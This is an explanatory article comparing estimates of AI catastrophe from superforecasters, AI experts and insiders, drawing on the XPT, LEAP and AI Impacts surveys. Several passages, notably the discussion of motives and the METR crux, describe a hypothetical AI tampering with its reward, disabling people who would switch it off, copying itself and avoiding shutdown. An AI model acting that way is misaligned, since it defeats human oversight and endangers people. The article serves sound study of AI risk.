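# Choosing among superforecaster, AI expert and industry insider estimates of AI catastrophe

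## Who gives these estimates, and what do their numbers mean?

An estimate of AI catastrophe is the probability someone assigns to AI killing a large part of humanity or permanently taking control from it. People in the field often call this number "p(doom)", short for probability of doom. Estimates range from about 0.1% to more than 50%, and most come from superforecasters, AI experts and industry insiders.

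A superforecaster is someone who was among the most accurate participants in past forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical and economic questions that resolved within about a year. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes one way to qualify, which is to score high on Good Judgment Open, an online geopolitical tournament whose operator adds the best performers to its pool of superforecasters. Most superforecasters qualified earlier, through research tournaments in the early 2010s. An AI expert studies AI, its safety or its policy professionally, though the exact definition varies between studies. An industry insider is a current or recent employee or executive of a company that develops frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day.

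The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has run two studies that compare superforecasters with experts. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had 169 participants and ran from June to October 2022. FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* credited both groups with "distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity's future". The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly since 2025. Neither study treats insiders as a separate group, so their estimates mostly reach the public through interviews and social media posts.

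AI experts and industry insiders overlap a good deal, so a comparison of their estimates partly counts the same people on both sides. Of the 277 "experts" in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 57 were industry professionals, about a fifth; the rest were computer scientists, economists and think-tank researchers. Evan Hubinger leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, so he is both an AI safety researcher and an employee of a developer. People also move between the groups. Paul Christiano once ran alignment research (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) at OpenAI. He left, then joined the company's board in September 2026, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of neural networks, resigned from Google in 2023 and counts here as an AI expert.

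### How forecasters state and score a probability

A probability forecast attaches a number to an event that somebody can later check. The psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed early on that many pundits avoid making such forecasts. According to a September 2026 Financial Times column by the economist Tim Harford, Tetlock's remedy was to tie each forecast to an objective measure and a deadline. For example, "The country may soon face a currency crisis" would become "There is a 20% chance that the currency loses a quarter of its value by 31 December."

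Once the deadline passes, the forecast can get a Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A person's score is the average over all the questions they answered. Someone who gives rain an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry. Lower is better, and answering 50% to every question earns 0.25. The score separates people poorly on rare events. If one forecaster gives an event 1%, another gives it 10%, and it doesn't happen, they score 0.0001 and 0.01. Both scores are far better than 0.25, even though one forecaster's probability was ten times the other's.

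Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If a forecaster gave 10% to each of a hundred events and about ten of them occurred, she was well calibrated at that level. This check requires many events, so nobody can use it on forecasts of human extinction alone, because extinction can happen only once.

A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. If it rained in a town on 90 of the last 300 October days, 30% is a sensible first estimate of the chance of rain there on an October day, absent other information. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, contrasts rain and plane crashes, which have long records, with AI extinction, which has none, and calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still)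 too unreliable to inform policy*, similarly object that these numbers come from no validated model or method, unlike almost every other quantitative forecast that policymakers meet. They don't object to forecasting itself, and Narayanan advises LEAP. They are right about where the numbers come from, but their objection applies as much to a superforecaster's 0.1% as to an insider's 10%, so it isn't a reason to prefer the lower figure.

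### The current estimates

LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, has the most exact wording of the recent sources. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), defines the event as a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that within five years kills more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' overall medians. The superforecasters' medians come second-hand from Insider.gr's translation of a Bloomberg article.

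AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks a broader question. It collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reported the results. The question, quoted from the 2023 round in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), is about AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" and sets no deadline.

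The other well-known figures come from individuals. Hubinger posted his on X in September 2026, in support of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. He gave it as a personal view, and Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* adds that he considers the risk from today's models low. He wrote "within the next decade", which runs to 2036, but the summary above Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) says "this decade", and both Shendruk and the headline of The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) give 2030. Coxon had spoken of "the end of the decade", which may explain the confusion. The difference matters because a 10% risk spread evenly over ten years comes to only about 4% by the end of 2030, and less if the danger lies in models that don't exist yet.

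In a BBC interview, Hinton called a p(doom) of 10% "not unreasonable", which is closer to accepting a number than producing one. According to Harford, he added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". The time limit comes from a paraphrase in NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, in which AI kills all humans "potentially within a decade".

The 25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, needs the most care because FRI reports it in altered form. FRI's September 2026 post says that Amodei has estimated a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, and links to an Axios report of a conference in Washington a year earlier. According to that report, *Amodei on AI* (2025), he said that he hated the term p(doom), and that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" and a 75% chance of their going "really, really well". Those words don't mention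 extinction or a date. FRI's reading has some basis, since the interviewer had asked for his p(doom), which Axios explains as the probability that AI destroys humanity. But his two figures add up to 100%, so the 25% has to include every future that doesn't go really, really well, presumably including a permanent dictatorship as well as extinction. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* interpreted his words about that broadly, including badly misused AI and threats to "societal systems". It is safest to treat the 25% as an upper limit on his probability of extinction, with no date attached.

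| Who | Estimate | Horizon | Event | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in LEAP (median) | 0.1% / 0.88% / 2.4% | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | AI catastrophe: more than 10% of people die within five years | May–June 2026; Insider.gr |
| AI experts in LEAP (median) | 0.3% / 2% / 5% | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | AI catastrophe, as above | May–June 2026; Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | median 10%, mean 18.3% | none | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | December 2024; Portfolio |
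| Geoffrey Hinton, AI expert | 10% "not unreasonable" | a decade, in paraphrase | AI kills all humans | Reported September 2026; Harford, NDTV |
| Evan Hubinger, insider | over 10% | the next decade | AI kills all humans | September 2026; Financial Express |
| Dario Amodei, insider | 25% | none | Things go "really, really badly" | September 2025; Axios |

Some people from the labs give higher estimates. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, according to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech site SMARTmania. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, a 2026 paper, lists Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at about 50% with no time horizon. It also lists Marcus Williams of OpenAI at a reported 70% within three years if there is neither regulation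 nor a coordinated slowdown.

### Four events under one name

The table covers four different events, only some of which include others. Extinction is the narrowest. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the word literally, to mean "the last human drawing the last breath" (Scripps News, *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*). The XPT's definition also included a fall in population below 5,000. Almost any extinction would also kill 10% of humanity within five years, so a consistent forecaster can't give extinction a higher probability than catastrophe over the same period. Disempowerment doesn't require any deaths, so a world in which AI systems permanently hold all the power while people live in comfort could count under AI Impacts' definition but wouldn't under LEAP's.

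Some studies set a far lower threshold for "catastrophe" than LEAP does. A panel of 272 experts convened by researchers at MIT judged 18 of 24 categories of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains that the study counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic. LEAP's threshold is 10% of the world's 8.3 billion people, or 830 million deaths. The headline "experts see a 10% chance of AI catastrophe by 2030" would therefore be fair for the MIT panel, but it would overstate the LEAP experts' estimate more than thirtyfold.

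LEAP respondents' estimates depend heavily on the size of the event. FRI also asked them about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave it 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, but the median superforecaster gave an AI catastrophe by the same year 0.88%. Superforecasters are thus less worried than experts about mass death but, if anything, more worried about serious accidents. The two groups disagree about how likely AI harm is to grow from serious accidents to mass death.

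Different time horizons can also make estimates seem further apart than they are, as answers from AI models roughly illustrate. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the result of asking 241 language models the AI Impacts question. FRI asked four leading models about deaths on LEAP's scale, and their median estimates were 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The two sets of models differ, so the comparison is loose, but a reader who saw only the 0.47% and the 10% would assume a large disagreement where there may be hardly any.

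Some estimates also depend on how fast AI is assumed to progress. The LEAP experts' median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is 2% in the slow scenario, where AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and 10% in the rapid one, where by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. An insider who assumes rapid progress and an expert who doubts it could therefore report quite different numbers while agreeing about how dangerous such AI would be. Expectations about politics affect estimates too. Some LEAP respondents thought that warning events would lead to protective rules before deaths reached the 10% threshold. A low estimate based on that view assumes that governments will act, so it would be a mistake to cite it as a reason against government action.

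The same survey can suggest that researchers became twice as worried or only slightly more worried, depending on which average is used. In the AI Impacts data, the median estimate doubled from 5% to 10% between the 2023 and 2024 rounds, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The mean is well above the median because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. The middle half of answers runs from 1% to 25%, according to figures that the commentator Richard Hanania cites.

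Different definitions may explain all of the disagreement between the two expert surveys, since the same person could give 5% to a catastrophe by 2100 and 10% to extinction or disempowerment at any time. But Hubinger gives over 10% to the death of everyone by about 2036, while the median LEAP expert gives 2% to a much less extreme event over more than twice as long, so correcting for the different definitions would widen the gap between them.

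### What the choice is worth in lives

In a world of 8 billion people, a policy that removes a tenth of the risk of extinction from AI saves an expected 8 billion × the probability of extinction × 0.1 lives. That is about 3 million lives at the superforecasters' median in the XPT (0.38%), 24 million at the AI experts' median in the same tournament (3%), and 80 million at the bottom of Hubinger's range (10%).

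The XPT medians cover the period to 2100, while Hubinger's figure covers ten years. If the expected saving is spread evenly over each period, which is crude, it comes to roughly 39,000 lives a year on the superforecasters' figure, 308,000 on the experts' and 8 million on Hubinger's. This widens the gap between the superforecasters' figure and Hubinger's from 26-fold to about 200-fold.

The choice of estimate hardly matters for a cheap policy. If the measure costs $100 billion, the price per expected life saved is about $33,000 at the lowest estimate and $1,250 at the highest, and rich countries routinely pay far more than either to prevent a road death. The choice matters more when a policy would itself lead to deaths. Suppose a long pause in AI development removed the same tenth of the risk but delayed medical advances that would have saved 10 million people. The pause would be worth it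 at the experts' 3% but not at the superforecasters' 0.38%.

The formula also shows how much the answer changes when an analyst confuses one event with another. If the LEAP superforecasters' 2.4% by 2100 is treated as the probability of extinction, the formula yields 19 million lives. But the event they forecast starts at 800 million deaths in a world of 8 billion, and using that minimum yields 1.9 million. Amodei's 25% can't be used in the formula because he didn't say how many people die if things go "really, really badly."

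## What did the 2022 tournament find?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was the first systematic attempt to ask superforecasters and experts the same precisely worded questions about human extinction. Ezra Karger, an economist and FRI's research director, helped run it with Tetlock. Shortly before it opened, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and it is hard to find short-run events that stand in for the long-run outcome. The XPT tried to address these problems by rewarding participants for good arguments as well as accurate forecasts.

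### How the tournament worked

The recruitment call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, invited anyone who had studied existential risk "formally or informally" and could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. It offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. Karger said on the 80,000 Hours podcast (*#200*, Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that about 500 people applied and that research assistants decided which of them counted as experts.

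The tournament's final count was 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to FRI's later reports. Some early posts swap the two numbers, including one that FRI wrote with Rose Hadshar. But the table in that post shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, so more than 80 must have taken part. The 80 experts included specialists in nuclear weapons, biology and climate, so only about 30 AI experts answered the questions about AI.

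The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. FRI then put superforecasters and experts on separate teams, with experts from all the fields mixed together, and asked everyone to discuss and revise their forecasts. In the third stage, it merged these into teams that included both superforecasters and experts. Finally, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts, and its members could revise their own again. Everyone answered the main questions about catastrophe and extinction, along with a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. They also wrote more than five million words explaining their reasons. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

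FRI rewarded participants in three ways. It set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 to reward accuracy on questions that would resolve by then. It gave cash prizes to participants whose teammates voted their comments and explanations the most useful. For questions about 2050 and 2100, which would resolve too late for accuracy bonuses, it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will say.

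For the long-run forecasts, participants gave their own probability and separately predicted other people's answers, but only the second could earn them money. Karger says that FRI's report mainly uses the participants' own probabilities, so the medians for 2050 and 2100 reflect honest opinions that were not paid for accuracy. Hadshar's description of the long-run forecasts as "incentivized" therefore applies only to the predictions of other people's answers.

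### The AI forecasts

These are the medians that Hadshar reports for AI catastrophe (more than 10% of humanity dying within five years) and AI extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left):

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
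| AI extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median for extinction by 2100 is roughly ten times the superforecasters'. People often summarise the gap as tenfold, but that doesn't fit the other forecasts. For extinction by 2030, the experts' median is 200 times higher. For catastrophe, the ratio falls from 35 in 2030 to less than 6 in 2100, while the gap in percentage points widens from a third of a point to almost ten. Karger advises choosing the measure that fits the purpose. Ratios are useful for cost-benefit calculations, and percentage points for a government that wants to keep the risk below a fixed level, such as 5%.

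The medians suggest that the two groups disagreed mostly about whether AI would cause mass death, and had similar views on how likely that was to end in extinction. For 2100, dividing each group's median probability of extinction from AI by its median probability of catastrophe from AI gives 18% for superforecasters and 25% for AI experts. Dividing one median by another is crude, so this is only a rough comparison.

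The experts and superforecasters were fairly close on how fast AI would improve. According to Karger, the experts expected an advanced AI system, which FRI defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and the superforecasters expected it by 2060. The experts expected AI to have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters by 2050. But the experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Karger thinks this difference helps to explain the disagreement about risk. Someone can expect very capable AI and still think society will absorb it gradually and under regulation. Even when FRI asked superforecasters to assume human-level AI by 2070, their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose only to 1%.

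The gap between superforecasters and experts on catastrophe by 2100 is much narrower in LEAP's 2026 medians (2.4% for superforecasters and 5% for experts), mostly because the expert figure is lower. But LEAP surveyed a different and broader set of experts, so the lower figure isn't evidence that the XPT's experts became less worried.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) found the two groups about equally accurate overall on 38 resolved near-term questions, so those results don't show which group to believe.

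### Was the gap special to AI?

Superforecasters and experts disagreed more about AI than about any other risk, measured in percentage points, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results. AI looks less unusual when the gaps are measured as ratios. Nuclear experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100 at 0.55% and superforecasters at 0.074%, a sevenfold gap, compared with an eightfold gap for AI.

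The two groups disagreed less on questions with a historical base rate. The blogger Scott Alexander made this point in *The Extinction Tournament* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), using a question about natural plagues. Data from past centuries suggested a chance of about 20% by 2100, and after allowing for better medicine, the experts estimated 8% and the superforecasters 4%. Both groups put the chance of extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%. Karger had wondered before the tournament whether experts would simply be more worried about everything, and this result persuaded him that they weren't.

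Part of the gap between estimates of AI risk may reflect people's general outlook rather than their views about AI. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. Karger suspects that some people see the world as fragile and others see it as resilient, but he says the data can't show whether such beliefs are justified or just optimism or pessimism.

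Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, nearly twice their figure for AI. They gave pathogens a 1.8% chance, including 0.8 percentage points for engineered ones. FRI asked about engineered pathogens only in a survey after the tournament, because its funders had worried that discussing them could spread dangerous ideas. However, superforecasters considered AI five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause human extinction, and about thirty times as likely as pathogens.

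The median probability of extinction from any cause by 2100 was 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. These figures are easy to mistake for the ones about AI, and Karger quotes them that way at one point in the podcast.

### Disagreement inside each group

Individual answers varied far more than the medians. For human extinction caused by AI by 2100, the highest superforecaster estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest, even excluding those who answered zero. At least a tenth of superforecasters gave a probability below one in five million. Two AI experts also gave tiny probabilities, but the rest were spread fairly evenly from about one in a thousand to near certainty. For extinction by 2030, the AI experts' answers spanned about ten orders of magnitude.

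The groups' estimates therefore overlap. An AI expert who put the risk at one in a thousand was less worried than the median superforecaster, and the statement "AI experts think the risk is 3%" is true of very few of them.

A median can still be informative when forecasts vary widely. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that the confidence intervals for all-cause extinction were narrow. The upper limit was about twice the lower limit for superforecasters and three times for experts, while the two groups' medians differed by a factor of six. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the difference. The AI experts' median is less certain because it comes from only about 30 people.

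### What the teams argued

Each team summarised its members' arguments, and Hadshar sorted these by subject. One dispute was about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time. Sceptics thought that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, might need at least one more fundamental breakthrough, and noted that AI enthusiasts' earlier predictions had not come true on time. One team also expected criminals and hostile states to slow development by poisoning training data or sabotaging server farms. On the other side, teams pointed out that AI had often progressed faster than experts predicted, and that the language model GPT-3 could do simple sums without being programmed to.

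The teams then disagreed about whether AI could kill so many people. One team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes. The less worried teams argued that an AI trying to avoid being switched off would gain nothing by hunting these people down, and another team compared them to raccoons, which wouldn't threaten the AI either. These teams also argued that armed forces would fight back, and that AI that helps design a pathogen might also help design a vaccine. The more worried teams listed possible means, including engineered pathogens, nuclear war, control of supply chains and self-replicating nanomachines. They added that an AI able to improve itself might invent weapons no one has thought of.

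The argument about remote survivors is a good reason to consider extinction much less likely than catastrophe. But it doesn't justify a lower estimate for catastrophe, which requires the deaths of only a tenth of humanity, because far more people than that live within easy reach.

Participants also disagreed about whether an AI would have a motive to kill people. Some saw no reason for it to bear humans ill will, and thought it might look for resources in space or prefer controlling people to killing them. The best reply is that an AI could have a reason to harm people without bearing them ill will. Suppose a system has learned to maximise a numerical reward. It may find tampering with the reward easier than earning it. People who noticed the tampering would want to switch the system off or change it. A capable system could foresee this, so it would have a reason to disable them first.

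People might also die as a side effect. One team imagined an AI that removed oxygen from the air to stop metal from rusting, and another imagined one that cooled the planet to suit its computers. These changes would reach the Sahara too, so the argument about remote survivors wouldn't apply. But they require an AI that already controls the atmosphere, which is a lot to assume.

The last dispute was about what people would do. Sceptics expected governments to regulate AI, and operators to keep it away from critical systems because the danger would be obvious. They also expected safety research to keep growing, with help from AI. Others answered that operators would give AI control of critical systems because it would run them much more efficiently. They thought safety work was falling behind and that developers might get only a few chances to correct a dangerous system.

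Much of the disagreement is about how many things have to go wrong. The sceptics thought a catastrophe would require a breakthrough, a motive, a workable method and a failure of human defences, and multiplying several modest probabilities gives a small one. The worried teams saw many routes to disaster, and one team wrote that "all it takes is one careless actor". Both arguments are valid, so the answer depends on whether the safeguards would fail independently. An AI much more capable than people might defeat several of them at once, in which case multiplying the probabilities as if they were independent would understate the risk.

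### Where they would spend the money

Before and after the tournament, FRI also asked participants how they would divide resources among the risks. One question was about an extra $10,000, another was about 100 new researchers, and a third was about $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on preventing catastrophes.

Both groups gave AI the largest share of the money in every case but one. On the $50 billion question after the tournament, superforecasters put nuclear risk first and AI second. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters may think nuclear risk deserves more money in total, but that AI's current funding is too low.

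A funder with a little more to spend can use this agreement to favour AI without deciding which group is right. The agreement is less useful to a government considering a long pause in AI development, because the participants were only dividing resources already meant for reducing risk.

### Criticisms of the design

Many critics doubt that the experts had enough expertise. Alexander quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament who was more worried about AI than most, who said he met nobody with "substantial expertise in machine learning". McCluskey dealt with only a small fraction of the participants, so his experience may not be representative. But Karger concedes that FRI recruited experts in a "somewhat ad hoc" way, partly through its own professional networks, and calls the result a convenience sample. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists,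 a movement that takes AI risk unusually seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Three other superforecasters told Karger that they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. If many others stayed away for that reason, the superforecasters' medians are too high.

Participants also complained about the workload and the format. McCluskey thought 59 questions spread the discussion too thinly, and would have preferred to concentrate on a few, such as how suddenly AI would pass from human to superhuman ability. Another participant wrote in a comment on FRI's announcement that he had spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast. Feedback often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his reasoning, and he described his teammates as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Someone else wanted to set up calls because they found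 comment threads a poor way to discuss such complicated subjects.

Karger accepts some of this. He followed the discussions as they happened, and says that some were excellent while others were like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". He would now ask fewer questions and give the debates more structure. But he points out that critics can always say participants should have spent longer, and he believes the XPT got more engagement from experts than any earlier study of these risks. That is a fair defence of the XPT in comparison with ordinary surveys, but it doesn't show that the arguments about AI got a full hearing. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side changed the other's views much.

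Experts dropped out at a higher rate than superforecasters (51% compared with 19%). Karger calls this a big problem for measuring how far people changed their minds, but a small one for the final medians, because those who stayed barely moved. This defence fits the AI experts less well, because their median for extinction by 2100 fell from 6% in the first stage to 3% at the end. Karger suggests that persuasion or news about AI safety may have caused the drop, but it could also have happened because the more worried experts left. An analyst who uses the 3% should therefore check whether 6% would lead to a different decision.

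The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research, commissioned reviews of FRI's original report. After a journal published a revised version, The Unjournal asked the AI model Claude to compare the two. According to Claude's comparison, some changes may have reflected the reviewers' comments, but the authors hadn't adopted several major suggestions, including a request for more statistical inference. The Unjournal acknowledged that the reviewers or Claude could be mistaken. The request for more statistical inference seems reasonable, especially for the AI results, given how few AI experts answered.

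The forecasts are also old. Alexander noted that the estimate of AI catastrophe on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, rose from 6% in summer 2022 to 15% a year later, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. FRI asked a few XPT forecasters again in May 2023, and most of them kept their original numbers. This was a small sample of the 169 participants, but it makes it less likely that the estimates were low only because of when they were made.

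The most troubling evidence comes from FRI's own survey of the public. Several hundred people first gave a median probability of 2% to AI causing human extinction by 2100. FRI then showed them the odds of eight or ten rare events and asked them to answer again in odds. Their median fell to one in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. Karger found in follow-up work that several respondents had chosen the lowest number on the list, so they may have meant only "very unlikely".

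An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because most experts had already thought carefully about the question and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. That is plausible, but as of September 2024 FRI hadn't run the experiment on either group. If a change of format lowered everyone's estimates by the same factor, the experts' probability of extinction by 2100 would still be about eight times the superforecasters', but the expected number of deaths calculated from either group's estimates would fall by that factor.

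## Why did months of argument not close the gap?

Neither side moved the other much during the XPT's four months of discussion. In their 2025 journal paper, Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, especially when nobody can soon prove them wrong. Participants could be embarrassed by a bad forecast for 2024 within two years, but probably never by a bad forecast for 2100.

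As support, the paper reports that the participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts on long-range questions but not on short-range ones. They also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk would be.

The first finding has an innocent explanation. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it is far more capable than humans would give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The second is harder to excuse, because participants could earn money on the long-range questions only by predicting other people's answers. But someone can misjudge colleagues' opinions and still be right about AI. The lack of feedback also affects both sides, since nobody can show before 2100 that a forecast of one in a million was too low.

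Karger and colleagues say the stalemate would be puzzling if participants were Bayesians, meaning people who revise their probabilities strictly according to the evidence, but it wouldn't be very puzzling if the evidence was weak. Suppose both groups saw something twice as likely in a world where AI causes extinction as in one where it doesn't. Bayes' rule would double each group's odds, taking the experts from 3% to 5.8% and the superforecasters from 0.38% to 0.76%. Both groups would have reasoned correctly, yet the ratio between their estimates would hardly have changed. A Bayesian would find it odder that neither group treated the other's disagreement as a reason to doubt its own view.

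### A second attempt

In April and May 2023, FRI ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that FRI chose 22 people because they disagreed. The 11 "sceptics", nine superforecasters and two experts, had put the chance of AI extinction below 1% in the XPT and explained their reasoning well. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, and FRI expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of them. Because FRI picked people from opposite ends of the debate, the gap between the two groups does not show how far superforecasters and AI experts differ in general.

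They estimated the probability that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. It is a much narrower event than the XPT's AI catastrophe.

Over eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this change came from the debate. GPT-4 had just come out, and of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said the reason was how policymakers and the public were responding to AI risk. One of those three halved an estimate of 60%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now looked more feasible. At the end, the highest estimate among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%, so the two groups still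 didn't overlap.

FRI considered four explanations for the disagreement: the groups hadn't understood each other, they expected different things by 2030, they expected different things in the longer run, or they saw the world differently in ways that go beyond AI.

### Did they misunderstand each other?

Critics of the XPT had suggested that superforecasters never properly heard the case for worrying about AI. This time, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics did background reading on AI risk, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists, including one from DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views.

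In a final survey, FRI asked everyone for the best arguments on both sides. Sceptics wrote that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard and that the case for worry is mostly theoretical. The concerned group listed the same points when describing the sceptics' position. The sceptics correctly reported that the concerned group thought that alignment was technically hard and that commercial incentives would make developers careless.

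Sceptics were much more likely than concerned participants to say that a good argument for concern was precaution, the idea that even an unlikely disaster deserves attention if it is bad enough. Someone can accept that argument and still put the risk at 0.1%. The concerned participants, however, mostly argued that disaster was quite likely.

FRI calls this "moderate evidence" against the idea that the groups disagreed because they misunderstood each other, and that seems about right. It concedes that there may be a deeper understanding than being able to summarise an argument, and that reaching it might take longer. Three of the 11 concerned participants were also dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group.

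It isn't unusual for opponents to finish an adversarial collaboration without agreeing. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such projects said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said no one's had, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Some of those scholars had run joint studies to test when each side's theory held, but no one can run such studies on human extinction.

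### How much is a crux worth?

If the two groups disagreed mainly about the next few years, events before 2030 should bring their forecasts closer together. FRI and the participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned 33 of them into questions for quick forecasts. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if the event happened. FRI then calculated how likely their answers implied a catastrophe would be if the event didn't happen.

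A good crux has to be reasonably likely to happen and has to matter if it does. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25% and has found a crux with a 20% chance of occurring. If it occurs, her estimate falls to 6.2%. If it doesn't, her estimate rises to 29.7%. These numbers have to average out to her current estimate:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

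If they averaged 20%, she would already expect to become less worried, so she should lower her estimate now. A large fall in the unlikely case is therefore balanced by a small rise in the likely one.

FRI values a crux by how much uncertainty it should remove. Its measure amounts to giving a forecaster at probability p an uncertainty of

−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

which is zero for someone who is certain and highest at 50%. With base-10 logarithms, the participant starts at 0.244. Her uncertainty would be lower than that if the crux occurred and higher if it didn't, and the weighted average is about 0.232. An oracle who told her whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe would remove all 0.244, so the crux is worth about 5% of an oracle. That was typical. The median concerned participant's best crux was worth about 5% of an oracle, and the median sceptic's about 10%.

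The sceptics' low estimates also limited how far they could expect to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently believe the evidence has more than a one-in-ten chance of raising her estimate to 1%.

### Why the best crux closed so little of the gap

The leading crux was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models could devise ways to copy themselves without human help, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. FRI compared every sceptic with every concerned participant, and this crux was expected to reduce disagreement the most in 49 of the 121 pairs. The runner-up, about AI writing and deploying new AI software, came first in only seven.

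These are the forecasts of the pair that FRI used to represent the typical effect:

| | Sceptic | Concerned participant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, current estimate | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

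The sceptic's estimate hardly changes whether or not evaluators find the abilities. If they do, the concerned participant would become more worried and the gap would widen. The gap narrows only if they don't and she becomes a little less worried.

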